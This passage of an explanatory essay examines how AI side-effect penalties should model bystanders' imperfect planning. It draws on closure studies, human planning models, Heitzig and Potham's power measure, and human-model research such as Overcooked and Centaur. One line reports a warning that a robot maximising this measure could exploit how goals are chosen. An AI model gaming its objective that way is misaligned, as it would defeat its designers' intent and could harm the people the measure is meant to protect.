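A more serious objection is that the ideal planner's loss is larger than $300. Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall in applications to driving distance and 54% to congestion at the remaining offices, where visitors waited 4.8 minutes longer and applications took 3.4 days longer to process. These delays are small, but they may come with hurried or worse help, which would hurt an ideal planner too. US rules also limit what applicants can pay a representative, which makes it harder for anyone to replace the lost help.

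The remaining 42% comes from other difficulties of changing offices, such as finding the next one and losing the ties between an office and local doctors. Deshpande and Li suggest several reasons why the total effect is so large. People may lack knowledge of the programme because they don't hear about it once the office has gone. They may plan poorly, giving too much weight to immediate hassle compared with later benefits. Or the closure may lead them to expect more trouble and rejection. The data can't separate these explanations, so the gap between $300 and $1,456 is evidence of a shortfall but doesn't measure it cleanly.

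The closures reduced applications by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 5% among college graduates. Applications fell by 34% among people whose claims the agency typically rejects at first and accepts on appeal, but by only 3% among those with the most severe conditions. Some people found other ways to apply. Online applications rose by about 14%, and the number of applicants with a representative rose by 26%.

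### When a pharmacy closes

Pharmacies offer a simpler comparison, because the next one sells the same pills. In *Association Between Pharmacy Closures and Adherence to Cardiovascular Medications*, Qato, Alexander and colleagues (2019) used US prescription records for people aged 50 and over. Their data included 92,287 users of statins, which lower cholesterol, whose pharmacy had closed. They compared this group with people whose pharmacies stayed open, weighted to match on age, neighbourhood, insurance and other characteristics.

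They measured adherence as the share of days on which a person had a supply of the drug. It was about 70% in both groups before the closures. In the first three months afterwards, it fell by 5.9 percentage points more among people whose pharmacy had closed, and the difference lasted throughout the year of follow-up. The table gives this fall for some of the groups.

| Statin users | Fall in adherence, percentage points |
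|---|---|
| All | 5.9 |
| In areas with the fewest pharmacies | 8.0 |
| In areas with the most pharmacies | 5.6 |
| Had filled every prescription at the pharmacy that closed | 6.8 |
| Had filled under half of their prescriptions there | 3.4 |
| Had also used mail order or another non-retail source | 2.8 |
| Next refill due within 14 days of the closure | 14.7 |
| Next refill due more than 30 days after the closure | 1.9 |

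The areas with the most pharmacies had at least 0.82 per square mile. If pharmacies were scattered at random at that density, the nearest would be about half a mile away on average, so an ideal planner would lose a few minutes per refill. Yet adherence in these areas fell almost as much as it did overall, so long journeys can't be the main explanation.

People who already had a second source lost much less. They may simply be better organised, but the pattern also fits the idea that switching to a familiar source is easier than finding a new one. The timing of the next refill also seems to matter, though partly because people with pills left over stay covered for a while whatever they do.

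Most of the fall came from people who stopped altogether. In the year after the closure, 23.8% of those affected never refilled their statin prescription, compared with 12.8% of the others. So 87.2% of those affected would have refilled if their pharmacy had stayed open, and 76.2% did, which means roughly seven in eight of those who would have refilled found another way. That makes q, the chance that a bystander finds a remaining route, about 0.87. The goal measure would show no harm, and the policy measure would overstate the number of people who lost the goal about eightfold. This value of q is for a well-known kind of shop with a sign outside, and q would be much lower for an unmarked shortcut.

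Some of those who seem to have stopped may have moved to a pharmacy outside the data, which cover only about two thirds of independent pharmacies. Qato and colleagues checked for this, for example by looking only at people who kept filling some prescription in the records, and still found a fall. Closures may also coincide with other changes in a neighbourhood that affect how people take their medicine. The researchers didn't look at whether anyone's health suffered.

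Adherence also fell more than average among people with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes (8.1 points), and among users of independent pharmacies and people in rural areas (7.9 points each). The effect extends beyond heart drugs. *Building on the 2025 National Academies Pharmacy Workshop* (2026) cites a 2024 report that found fewer refills of anticonvulsants, which prevent seizures, after pharmacies closed.

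### When a polling place moves

In 2003, Los Angeles County merged many of its voting precincts before an election for governor, so some people had to vote somewhere new. Brady and McNulty (2011), in *Turning Out to Vote*, found that this reduced turnout at polling places by 3.03 percentage points. Absentee voting rose by 1.18 points, which made up for about four in ten of the lost polling-place votes and left a net fall of 1.85 points.

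Distance explained only part of the drop in in-person voting. Brady and McNulty found that people whose polling place moved were about two percentage points less likely to vote in person on election day, even when the new one was as close to home as the old one. An ideal planner who knows everything relevant would lose nothing from such a move, so a penalty based on optimal value would be zero. Registered Democrats were more sensitive to polling place changes than registered Republicans.

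*Polling Place Location and the Costs of Voting* (Bagwe, Margitic and Stashko, 2026) compared voters on either side of precinct boundaries in Pennsylvania and Georgia. Each extra mile to the polling place reduced the chance of voting in person by 1 to 3 percentage points, and by two to three times as much among people who lived closest. Where voters could vote by mail, more of them did so as the distance grew.

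Other estimates vary widely. In an earlier paper, Margitic cites one study in which an extra mile reduced turnout by 4 to 12 points, and two from North Carolina that found no effect of distance.

Voting is also weaker evidence of a planning shortfall than disability benefits are. A single vote almost never decides an election, so somebody who votes out of mild habit or duty may lose little by staying home. If they stop voting when the trip becomes slightly more annoying, they may be doing what an ideal planner with the same preferences would do. That explanation is much less plausible for somebody who gives up $20,800.

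### When losing the usual route helps

All of these closures took away something people were using, but people's usual route isn't always the best one. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the 270 London Underground stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used the strike to find out whether commuters had been taking their best routes. They followed the same people before, during and after the strike, using records from the plastic cards that most passengers pay with. They counted as commuters only those who travelled in the morning rush hour on all 18 working days without a strike.

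Around one commuter in 20 kept their new route after a two-day strike ended and the closed stations reopened, as Larcom and colleagues report in *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015). These commuters had now tried both routes, and two days is too short for a new habit to take hold, so they presumably preferred the new one. If everybody had already been on their best route before the strike, they should all have gone back to it.

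The Underground map may partly explain their earlier choices. It shows how the lines connect but distorts distances, and Larcom and colleagues cite an estimate that the correlation between distances on the map and real ones is only 0.22. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, yet many passengers pay to ride between them. In the 2017 version of their paper, they found that the strike had a stronger lasting effect on commuters from areas where the map is more distorted. They think the effort of searching for a better route is not enough to explain why people hadn't found one before, so people seem to experiment too little.

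The strike brought these commuters' plans closer to the best available one. An ideal planner would already have known the better route, so the closure could only have made them worse off. A penalty based on optimal value would therefore count the strike as harmful while it lasted and miss what the commuters gained from it. It would be wrong in the same way about the overconfident patient, who is better off when a robot blocks the shortcut. In a University of Cambridge statement, the researchers attribute net gains to the disruption itself.

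That result depends on the strike having been short. The great majority of commuters didn't change their routes for good, and many of them had two difficult days and learned nothing useful. If the stations had stayed shut, people who were already on their best route would have kept losing time every morning, while those who had found a better one would have gained no more than they did. The one in 20 benefited from information, and a robot that knows of a better route can tell people about it without blocking the old one.

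## What model of planning can replace the optimal one?

When their pharmacy closed, most statin users switched to another pharmacy, but some stopped taking the drug. A penalty that reflects both outcomes needs a model in which people plan less well than an ideal planner but can still replan. The model also has to cover every goal that the penalty sums over.

### A policy for every goal

A goal-conditioned policy is a model that takes a goal and returns how a person with that goal would act. For the goal of reaching the clinic, it might return "follow the signs down the corridor", and for the goal of getting some air, "go back out through the front door". With such a model, an AI can calculate what the patient would achieve for each goal without knowing which one they have. In the penalty formula, a designer only has to replace each goal's value under the best policy with its value under the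 modelled policy.

Heitzig and Potham base their measure of human power on a policy of this kind. Their robot forms no beliefs about anyone's current goal, since goals change and are hard to identify. It needs only models of how people act on each goal and how the environment works. The modelled people respond to what the robot has done, but not to plans it hasn't revealed. For example, a patient can react to a pallet in the corridor, but not to the robot's intention to leave one there.

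The drawback of a goal-conditioned policy is that the AI has to predict how a person would pursue goals they may never have had. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their results about a modelled person apply to the real person only to the extent that the model is accurate. The policy can also follow any rule, including perfect planning, so the designer still has to choose one.

### Habits and random mistakes

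The simplest model assumes that people do what they usually do. A designer can often observe habits directly, but the model implies that people never look for another way, and most of the statin users did look for one.

In another model, the person takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes a wrong one at random. The main weakness is that all mistakes are equally likely, whatever their consequences, so a patient who misses the correct door is as likely to open the door to a lift shaft as the door to a broom cupboard.

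The designer also has to decide what "best" means for somebody who makes mistakes. If the modelled patient allows for their own mistakes when planning, blocking the corridor reduces what they can achieve by about 80. A patient who ignores them, like the overconfident patient, was never going to use the corridor, so blocking it makes no difference.

### Boltzmann choice

Boltzmann choice makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

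P(a) = exp(β_h × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β_h × Q(a′))

Q(a) is the value of taking action a, and the sum covers all available actions. The number β_h sets how closely the person follows these values. (The h stands for human and distinguishes β_h from the penalty weight β.) If β_h is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β_h grows, their choices approach those of an ideal planner.

At a junction with two doors, the odds of choosing the correct one are exp(β_h × D) to 1, where D is the difference in value between the doors. A patient who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so β_h × D is ln 4, or about 1.39. For a patient who is right 99% of the time, it is ln 99, or about 4.60. If the patients ignore the chance of later mistakes, D is 96 at every junction, so β_h is about 0.014 for the first patient and 0.048 for the second. Slightly more than tripling β_h reduces the loss caused by a blocked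 corridor from about 80 to about 3.

The loss is different again if the patient allows for later mistakes. A patient who expects to go wrong at the sixth door has little reason to choose carefully at the first. With the lower β_h, this patient still picks correctly 80% of the time at the last door, but only slightly more than 50% of the time at the first. The shortcut is then worth about 0.6 to them instead of 10. In the table, both patients reliably take the corridor while it is open.

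| Chance of choosing the last door correctly | β_h × 96 | Loss if the patient ignores later mistakes | Loss if the patient allows for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 80 | 89 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 57 | 86 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 33 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3 | 6 |

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the 2025 predecessor of Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, models people who allow for their later mistakes. Its supplement shows that this model can give several answers for the same β_h when a person can return to the same situation. A person who expects to choose badly later sees little at stake now and so chooses badly, which confirms the expectation. Expecting to choose well is self-confirming in the same way, because the person then sees more at stake. The AI therefore has no single value to put into its penalty. The 2026 paper avoids the problem by assuming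 that no situation recurs.

Boltzmann choice also makes a person's accuracy depend on the stakes. If the appointment were worth 1,000 instead of 100, with β_h still at 0.014, the model would predict fewer than one wrong door in a million. But a person doesn't know any more about what is behind an unmarked door because the appointment matters more. Heitzig and Potham limit this problem by valuing every goal at 1 if the person reaches it and 0 otherwise.

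A single β_h also applies equally to easy and hard choices. At the β_h where the patient gets 80% of the doors right, they choose the shortcut over the corridor about 24% of the time, even though signs point to the corridor. Heitzig and Potham allow β_h to vary with the situation, so it could be high where there are signs and low at the unmarked doors. This is more realistic, but the designer then needs many numbers instead of one.

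### Limited search and the cost of thinking

A depth-limited planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, roughly estimates the value of where each sequence leads, and takes the first step of the best one it finds. Suppose the patient has a floor plan but can follow it through only six junctions, the top of the range that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated for their board-game players. At each of the first four junctions, the clinic is too far ahead for the patient to plan a route to it, so both doors look equally good and the patient guesses. The chance of four correct guesses is 1/16. From the fifth junction, the patient can plan the rest of the route. The shortcut is therefore worth 96/16, or 6, and the patient loses 84 if the corridor is blocked. Each extra junction of depth doubles the value of the shortcut, until a patient who can look ten junctions ahead loses nothing.

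The main weakness of a fixed-depth model is that people don't always plan to the same depth. In the gem-collecting problems, people looked as far ahead as each problem required, but *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes shallower thinking about unfamiliar problems. Depth also depends on what counts as a step. Following signs for ten minutes may be a single step to a patient and several hundred to a robot that plans metre by metre.

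Another approach subtracts a penalty for thinking from the value of a plan, as Ho and colleagues did in their maze experiments. If the penalty is 1 for each door the patient has to work out, the shortcut is worth 96 − 10 = 86, and a blocked corridor leaves them 4 worse off. If the penalty is 5 per door, the shortcut is worth 46, and they are 44 worse off. Above 9.6 per door, the patient does better to go home.

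A model that weighs mental effort against walking time explains why a sensible person might ignore a better route, but it requires measuring both in the same units. It also still relies on an ideal planner, because it assumes people choose perfectly how much to think. Deciding what to leave out of a plan can be harder than solving the original problem.

### Plans that fit in a few rules

The models so far describe how well people choose among plans. Logicians have also tried limiting which plans a person can use. In *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano start by observing that people are bad at carrying out complex plans and unlikely to think of them.

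A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The person goes down the list and follows the first rule whose condition holds. The last condition always holds, so some rule always applies. The complexity of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions. A person counts as able to reach a goal if some strategy of complexity at most k guarantees it.

The corridor needs only two rules, "if there is a sign for the clinic, follow it" and "otherwise, walk straight on". Each condition takes one symbol, so the complexity is 2. For the shortcut, suppose the correct door is on the left at five of the ten junctions, in no particular pattern. The list needs a rule for each of those five, plus a default rule to go right, so its complexity is 6.

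If k is between 2 and 5, the patient can use only the corridor and loses 90 when the robot blocks it. If k is 6 or more, the patient can use the shortcut and loses nothing. The model cannot represent a patient who gets through the shortcut one time in ten.

This assumes the patient can tell the junctions apart. If they all look the same, the patient has to count them. For this case, the theory uses strategies whose conditions describe patterns in what has happened so far, and it measures a strategy's complexity by the size of its patterns.

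A designer can read a natural strategy and judge whether a person could follow it, which is harder to do with a table of probabilities. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020) applies natural strategies to elections, where one question is whether a voter can check that the system registered and counted her vote. *Natural strategic ability* (2019) shows that limiting the search to simple strategies also makes some questions about what agents can achieve significantly easier to compute.

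But as with the robber in the vault, a simple plan can exist without the person knowing it. "Whatever happens, dial 417" has a complexity of only 1, so a resident who has lost the code would still count as able to open the safe. The theory originally assumed that everyone knows the full state, but Jamroga, Malvone and Murano later extended it to imperfect information.

The measure also ignores the resources needed to carry out the plan. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone with a simple route but too little battery to complete it. The paper adds a fixed budget for actions, and conditions that can hold to a degree, such as being at a fairly safe distance. If the limits on complexity and budget are both fixed, the time needed to check an ability grows polynomially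 with the size of the problem. If the limits can vary, the check is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which no fast general method is known.

It is also unclear how to set k. In *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, Dima and Jamroga (2023) call a fixed number rudimentary and instead limit how fast the computation a strategy needs may grow with the size of the problem. Neither limit accounts for practice. A nurse who has worked in the building for ten years may go through all ten doors without thinking, while a first-time visitor needs the signs.

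### Heitzig and Potham's measure of power

Each of these models gives a value for one goal at a time. Heitzig and Potham combine the values for many goals into a measure of a person's power. It has two steps, and the first calculates how capable the person is of reaching a goal g from a state s:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the person has already reached g
- C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended without the person reaching g
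- C(s, g) = γ × E[C(next state, g)] otherwise

E averages over what might happen next if the person follows the modelled policy for g, so C is the chance that the person reaches the goal, discounted by how long it takes. Relative reachability uses almost the same formula, but with the best policy instead of the modelled one.

If γ is 0.99 per minute, a patient who takes the ten-minute corridor has a capability of 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. If the robot blocks the corridor, the patient has to try the four-minute shortcut and has a 0.107 chance of getting through, so the capability falls to 0.103. An ideal planner's capability would stay at 0.961.

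The second step adds up the capabilities over all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The result, I, is the person's power in bits. The number ζ is greater than 1 and sets how much extra weight the measure gives to goals the person can reach reliably. Somebody who can reach either of two goals with certainty has a power of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If ζ is 2, somebody who can reach any of four goals with probability 1/2 has a power of log₂(4 × (1/2)²), or 0 bits.

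Suppose the patient has only two possible goals, reaching the clinic and staying in the lobby. The patient is already in the lobby, so C is 1 for staying there.

| | Power of an ideal planner, bits | Power of the real patient, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Shortcut blocked | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Corridor blocked | 0.94 | 0.02 |

When the formula uses the patient's own policy, blocking the corridor removes nearly all of the patient's power, and blocking the shortcut removes none. With an ideal planner, the measure would be wrong in the same way as V*. The improvement comes entirely from the policy, not from the logarithm or exponent.

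Unlike optimal value, the measure also gives a robot that has blocked the corridor a reason to put up signs along the shortcut, because the signs would raise the patient's capability to 0.961.

### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive parts of the measure from axioms, which are conditions they think any good measure should meet.

| Part of the measure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
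| A goal is a set of acceptable states | Choice |
| Capability depends on the capabilities of the possible next states | Axioms |
| Capability is a discounted probability | Choice of the simplest form that the axioms allow |
| Power depends on a sum over goals | Axioms |
| Each capability has an exponent ζ greater than 1 | Axioms |
| Power is the logarithm of the sum | Axioms |
| ζ is 2 | Choice |
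| How people act on each goal | A model from outside the theory |

The exponent follows largely from two axioms. One requires power to rise if a person gets better at reaching a goal they could already reach fairly well and equally worse at reaching a harder one. The other requires the ranking of situations to stay the same if every goal takes equally longer to reach. The logarithm follows from requiring power in two unrelated settings to add up. In the 2025 paper, the choice of a logarithm was still "somewhat arbitrary".

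The case for setting ζ to 2 is symmetry. Suppose there are n possible outcomes. A person who can bring about any of them has log₂ n bits of power. If each outcome happens with probability 1/n whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × log₂ n. With ζ at 2, this is −log₂ n, which is as far below zero as the first result is above it. This symmetry isn't evidence about how much people value reliability.

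Under another axiom, only the capabilities should matter, not which goals they belong to. This gives every goal the same weight, so splitting one goal into many variations makes it count for more. If the list contains one goal of reaching the clinic and fifty of sitting in different lobby chairs, the chair goals dominate the measure. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest that a designer could weight goals by how likely they are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this kind of measure can exploit the choice of goals.

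The axioms also leave the model of the person open. The 2025 paper mixes habit with Boltzmann choice and assumes that people expect the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. The stated purpose of this assumption is to encourage the robot to make commitments, not to be realistic. Using it to measure harm to bystanders is risky, because it could make people look more helpless than they are. The supplement has a version in which people's choices depend on what they have observed, so the measure could in principle reflect a moved key or a missing label.

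Heitzig and Potham want their robot to increase people's power, while a side-effect penalty only discourages losses. A designer could replace V* with C in the general penalty formula. Heitzig and Potham also suggest using the measure as a constraint, so that the robot would help its user but take only actions that it doesn't expect to reduce people's combined power in the long run.

How the measure combines people matters a great deal to bystanders. The formula is

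P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and a user and a bystander have 1 bit each. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2, or 1. If the robot reduces the bystander's power to 0, the bystander's term alone is 1, so the sum is above 1 however much power the user gains. Combined power therefore falls, and no benefit to the user can make up for taking the bystander's last choice between two options.

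### How many options to offer

Heitzig and Potham use the measure to work out how many options a robot should give a person. Suppose each of m options achieves a different goal. The person wants one of them, which is worth 1 to them, and the others are worth 0. Under Boltzmann choice, their chance of picking the right one is

p = e^β_h / (e^β_h + m − 1)

The person's power is log₂(m × p^ζ), since each of the m goals has the same capability p. Adding an option increases m but reduces p. To find the best m, take the natural logarithm of m × p^ζ and set its derivative to zero:

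1/m = ζ / (e^β_h + m − 1)

Solving for m gives

m = (e^β_h − 1) / (ζ − 1)

If β_h is 3 and ζ is 2, the best number of options is about 19. An empowerment maximiser would offer as many as possible, because it assumes the person can make full use of every one.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power, bits | Empowerment, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
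| 19 | 53% | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 | 6.6 |

The best number depends heavily on β_h, falling to about 6 if β_h is 2 and rising to about 54 if it is 4.

Heitzig and Potham say that their robot avoids overwhelming people with options. But with ζ at 2 and β_h at 3, it would offer 19 options, and the person would pick the wrong one almost half the time. Unless β_h is small, the chance of success at the best menu size is always close to 1 − 1/ζ, so a designer who sets ζ to 2 for its symmetry also accepts an error rate of about one half. With ζ at 7 and β_h still at 3, the robot would offer 3 options, and the person would pick the right one 91% of the time.

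The same calculation can measure a side effect that doesn't show up in optimal value. Suppose a robot adds 90 documents to a shared folder that held 10. V* for finding a particular one of the original 10 doesn't fall, but under Boltzmann choice with β_h at 3, a colleague's chance of opening the right one drops from 69% to 17%.

The model probably overestimates this harm if the folder is well organised. It counts the options but doesn't account for their arrangement, and people can find a name in an alphabetical list of thousands. A more realistic β_h would depend on how the folder is organised, so the robot would also count sorting the documents as helpful.

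Empowerment and power can rank situations differently even for people who plan perfectly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations in which a person takes a single action with an uncertain result. They ranked the situations once by empowerment and once by a score that rises with power. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. Every possible outcome counted as a goal in these simulations, so useless options can't explain the difference.

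### When to ask for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham's other worked example concerns a person who wants a robot to do either A or B and sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot decides in advance how many matching orders it needs before it acts. If the person gives the same order every time, the robot obeys. If the orders conflict, the process starts again.

Let ε be the chance of a mistake each time, and n the number of orders needed. The chance of n correct orders is (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance of n wrong ones is εⁿ, and the chance of having to start again is q = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ − εⁿ. Adding up the discounted chances of success in the first round, the second round and so on gives

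C = γⁿ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (1 − γⁿq)

With a 10% mistake rate and γ at 0.99 per order, the best n is 2, so the robot asks for confirmation once. The 2025 paper recommended three orders for the same values because its formula did not discount the first round.

| Orders needed | Capability, 2026 formula | Capability, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.988 |
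| 4 | 0.941 | 0.980 |

Asking once is clearly better than not asking, but the choice between two orders and three hardly matters. With γ at 0.99, the best number rises from 1 when the person makes mistakes 1% of the time to 2 at 10% and 3 at 30%, then drops back to 2 at 48%. Someone who makes that many mistakes often fails to confirm a correct order, so further questions mostly waste time.

An ideal planner never gives the wrong order, so a robot that assumes one has no reason to ask for confirmation. But the calculation treats each mistake as independent, and somebody who has confused A with B will confirm the wrong order every time the robot asks. The calculation also assumes that the robot cares only about the person's power at that moment. If an action is irreversible, a robot that also cares about the person's later power has a further reason to wait, because the person can still change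 their mind until the robot acts.

### Tests of the measure

The menu and confirmation results are theoretical and follow from assumed values of β_h, ε and γ. The 2025 paper also includes a small simulation in which a locked door separates a person from part of a grid. The robot treats every open cell as a possible goal and doesn't know which one the person wants. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

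The simulation shows that a robot can learn to help without guessing a goal. But unlocking the door would help an ideal planner too, as returning the key did in Craft World. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether the model of imperfect planning made a difference.

Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper on estimating the measure in larger settings and testing it empirically, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. They say tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments are crucial.

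## Where would the AI get a model of how bystanders plan?

Heitzig and Potham's measure of power requires a model of how people would act on each goal, but their theory doesn't include one, so the designer has to find it. An AI can't infer both what people want and how well they plan just by watching them, though that is the obvious way to get such a model.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Suppose an AI sees a patient walk down the signposted corridor to the clinic every Monday. Three explanations fit this behavior perfectly. The patient may want to reach the clinic and be good at finding it. The patient may want to avoid the clinic but plan so badly that every attempt to stay away ends there. Or the patient may want nothing and simply walk down that corridor on Mondays.

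Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents their goals, and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The AI observes only the policy, π = p(R). For any π and any R, some planner makes this equation true, such as the one that returns π whatever reward function it is given. So even an AI that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation can't rule out any R.

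Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, the usual remedy in machine learning, doesn't help here, at least if one measures simplicity in a reasonable programming language. The explanation that a person wants nothing and always follows a policy π takes hardly more space to write down than π itself, while a realistic account of the person's goals and biases takes more. Reversing both the goals and the way the person chooses actions also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. It predicts the same behavior, because the worst action for the opposite goals is the best action for the original ones. The AI therefore needs assumptions about people that observation can't supply, perhaps including the assumption that somebody who swears at a locked door wanted it open.

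A side-effect penalty partly escapes the problem because it sums over many possible goals and doesn't depend on which ones anyone has. The AI still needs a goal-conditioned policy, which is the same thing as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner p, since both take a goal and return behaviour.

But watching the patient reveals at most what p returns for one goal. Calculating the penalty also requires knowing how the patient would look for the chapel or the car park. A planner that returns "walk down the corridor" for every goal fits the Monday observations as well as a sensible one does. An AI that used it would conclude that the patient could never have found the chapel, and therefore that nothing the AI did could make the chapel harder to find.

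Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by assigning goals. If they pay people to find the chapel, they can fairly safely assume that people want to find it, and then infer p for that goal from what people do. But they can't do this for every goal, or for every state the AI might bring about.

### Simulating people with the AI's own planner

The easiest option is for the AI to use its own planner. It can imagine itself in the bystander's place, with the bystander's goal, and work out what it would do. This gives an answer for any goal in any state, but a good planner finds nearly optimal policies, so the method brings back the assumption of optimal planning that the designer wanted to replace. As the AI gets better at planning, its simulation may become less like the bystander.

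*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed that assuming people plan optimally can hurt those who work with an AI. An opponent's unexpected mistake in a competitive game only helps the AI, but a partner's mistake in a cooperative game can be disastrous. In the paper's example, the AI picks a branch because a perfect partner would then get them both 8 points, but the human partner slips and they both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

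They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. They recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games for each of five kitchen layouts, and trained two models to imitate the players, each on a separate half of the recordings. The AI could use one as its model of humans, and the other stood in for a real partner.

AIs that had trained with copies of themselves did extremely well with those copies, but when paired with the stand-in human, they struggled even to match an agent that simply imitated people. An AI trained with the first imitation model did much better, although that model was crude enough to get stuck walking into things.

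In the experiment with real people, each of the 60 participants was paired with one type of AI in all five layouts. The AI trained with the human model scored higher than both alternatives in three layouts and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the other AIs.

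In a layout with two pots, the self-trained AI used only the top one. It waited for its partner to deliver soup from that pot while the partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it expected everyone to go round the same way and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

The second failure has little to do with bad planning, since going round the ring the other way works just as well. The self-trained AI acts as if its partner will play well and share its habits. A penalty based on optimal value also doesn't account for habits.

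These experiments are indirect evidence about side-effect penalties, because they measure how well a team does, not how much harm an AI causes to somebody outside the team. They also show that replacing an ideal partner with a poor model of a real one can cause failures. Carroll and colleagues built a second kind of AI that planned each move by search. It did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when it planned with one imitation model and played with the other, even though both models came from recordings of the same kind of player.

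Later researchers tried to account for more of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. An AI trained with a range of skilled partners still added onions, which made the soup worthless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an AI to work with partners who follow different conventions. In a test with 25 people, that AI was the only one of four to beat the average score of a person paired with an expert human.

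### Fitting a model to human data

Carroll and colleagues' imitation models are small examples of the second source, a model fitted to recorded behaviour. The best-known large one is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by training a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the results of 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. The data cover 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices.

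Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur gave those people's choices an average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for each task and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published log-likelihoods.) Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data, including one on logical reasoning and another with a long sequence of decisions. This matters because a penalty requires predictions about goals that nobody has tested.

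But calculating a penalty is harder than predicting the next choice. At each step of those tests, Centaur's input included everything the person had done so far. A robot deciding where to leave a pallet has no such record, because the patient hasn't encountered the pallet yet. It has to simulate the patient's whole search from the first step, basing each simulated choice on the ones before it.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur in this way. In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the odds swap without warning. People usually notice and switch within several rounds. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it generated all the choices itself, it switched less clearly, and in some runs it stuck with the first machine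 to the end. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not people. The study did use human data for a card-sorting test in which the rule changes unexpectedly. Centaur made many more errors than people did, including carrying on with the old rule.

Binz and colleagues had run their own simulations and found them realistic. In a different slot-machine task, Centaur scored an average of 54.1 and people scored 52.8. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur failed to reproduce the effect this task was designed to measure, which is that people explore more when they have more rounds left. So a simulated person can earn about as much as a real one while making different choices.

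The slot machines resemble a blocked corridor, since in both cases something that used to work stops working. A model with this fault would accurately predict that a patient will do the same as last week, until the robot leaves its pallet in the corridor. The model would then exaggerate the harm, because its simulated patients would never look for another route.

Another criticism is that Centaur may make little use of the goal. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took four tasks on which Centaur did best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. If Centaur relied on the instructions, it should have predicted people poorly in the first case and answered only "J" in the second. Yet it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, presumably by using patterns in the answers.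 It did significantly better with the proper instructions, so it doesn't ignore them completely. But a goal-conditioned policy has to change its behaviour when the goal changes, and one that largely overlooks the goal is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that returns the same behaviour whatever the goal.

Psychologists have also found that Centaur lacks some ordinary human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports criticism that it can recall more digits and react faster than people can, and the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes similar tests. A simulated resident with such a memory might restart the boiler without the note on the wall, so the robot would again conclude that throwing the note away does no harm.

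*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. A designer of penalties could accept that if the predictions were accurate. But when the robot creates a situation unlike any in the training data, there is little reason to trust the predictions of a model that leaves out the mechanism behind the behaviour.

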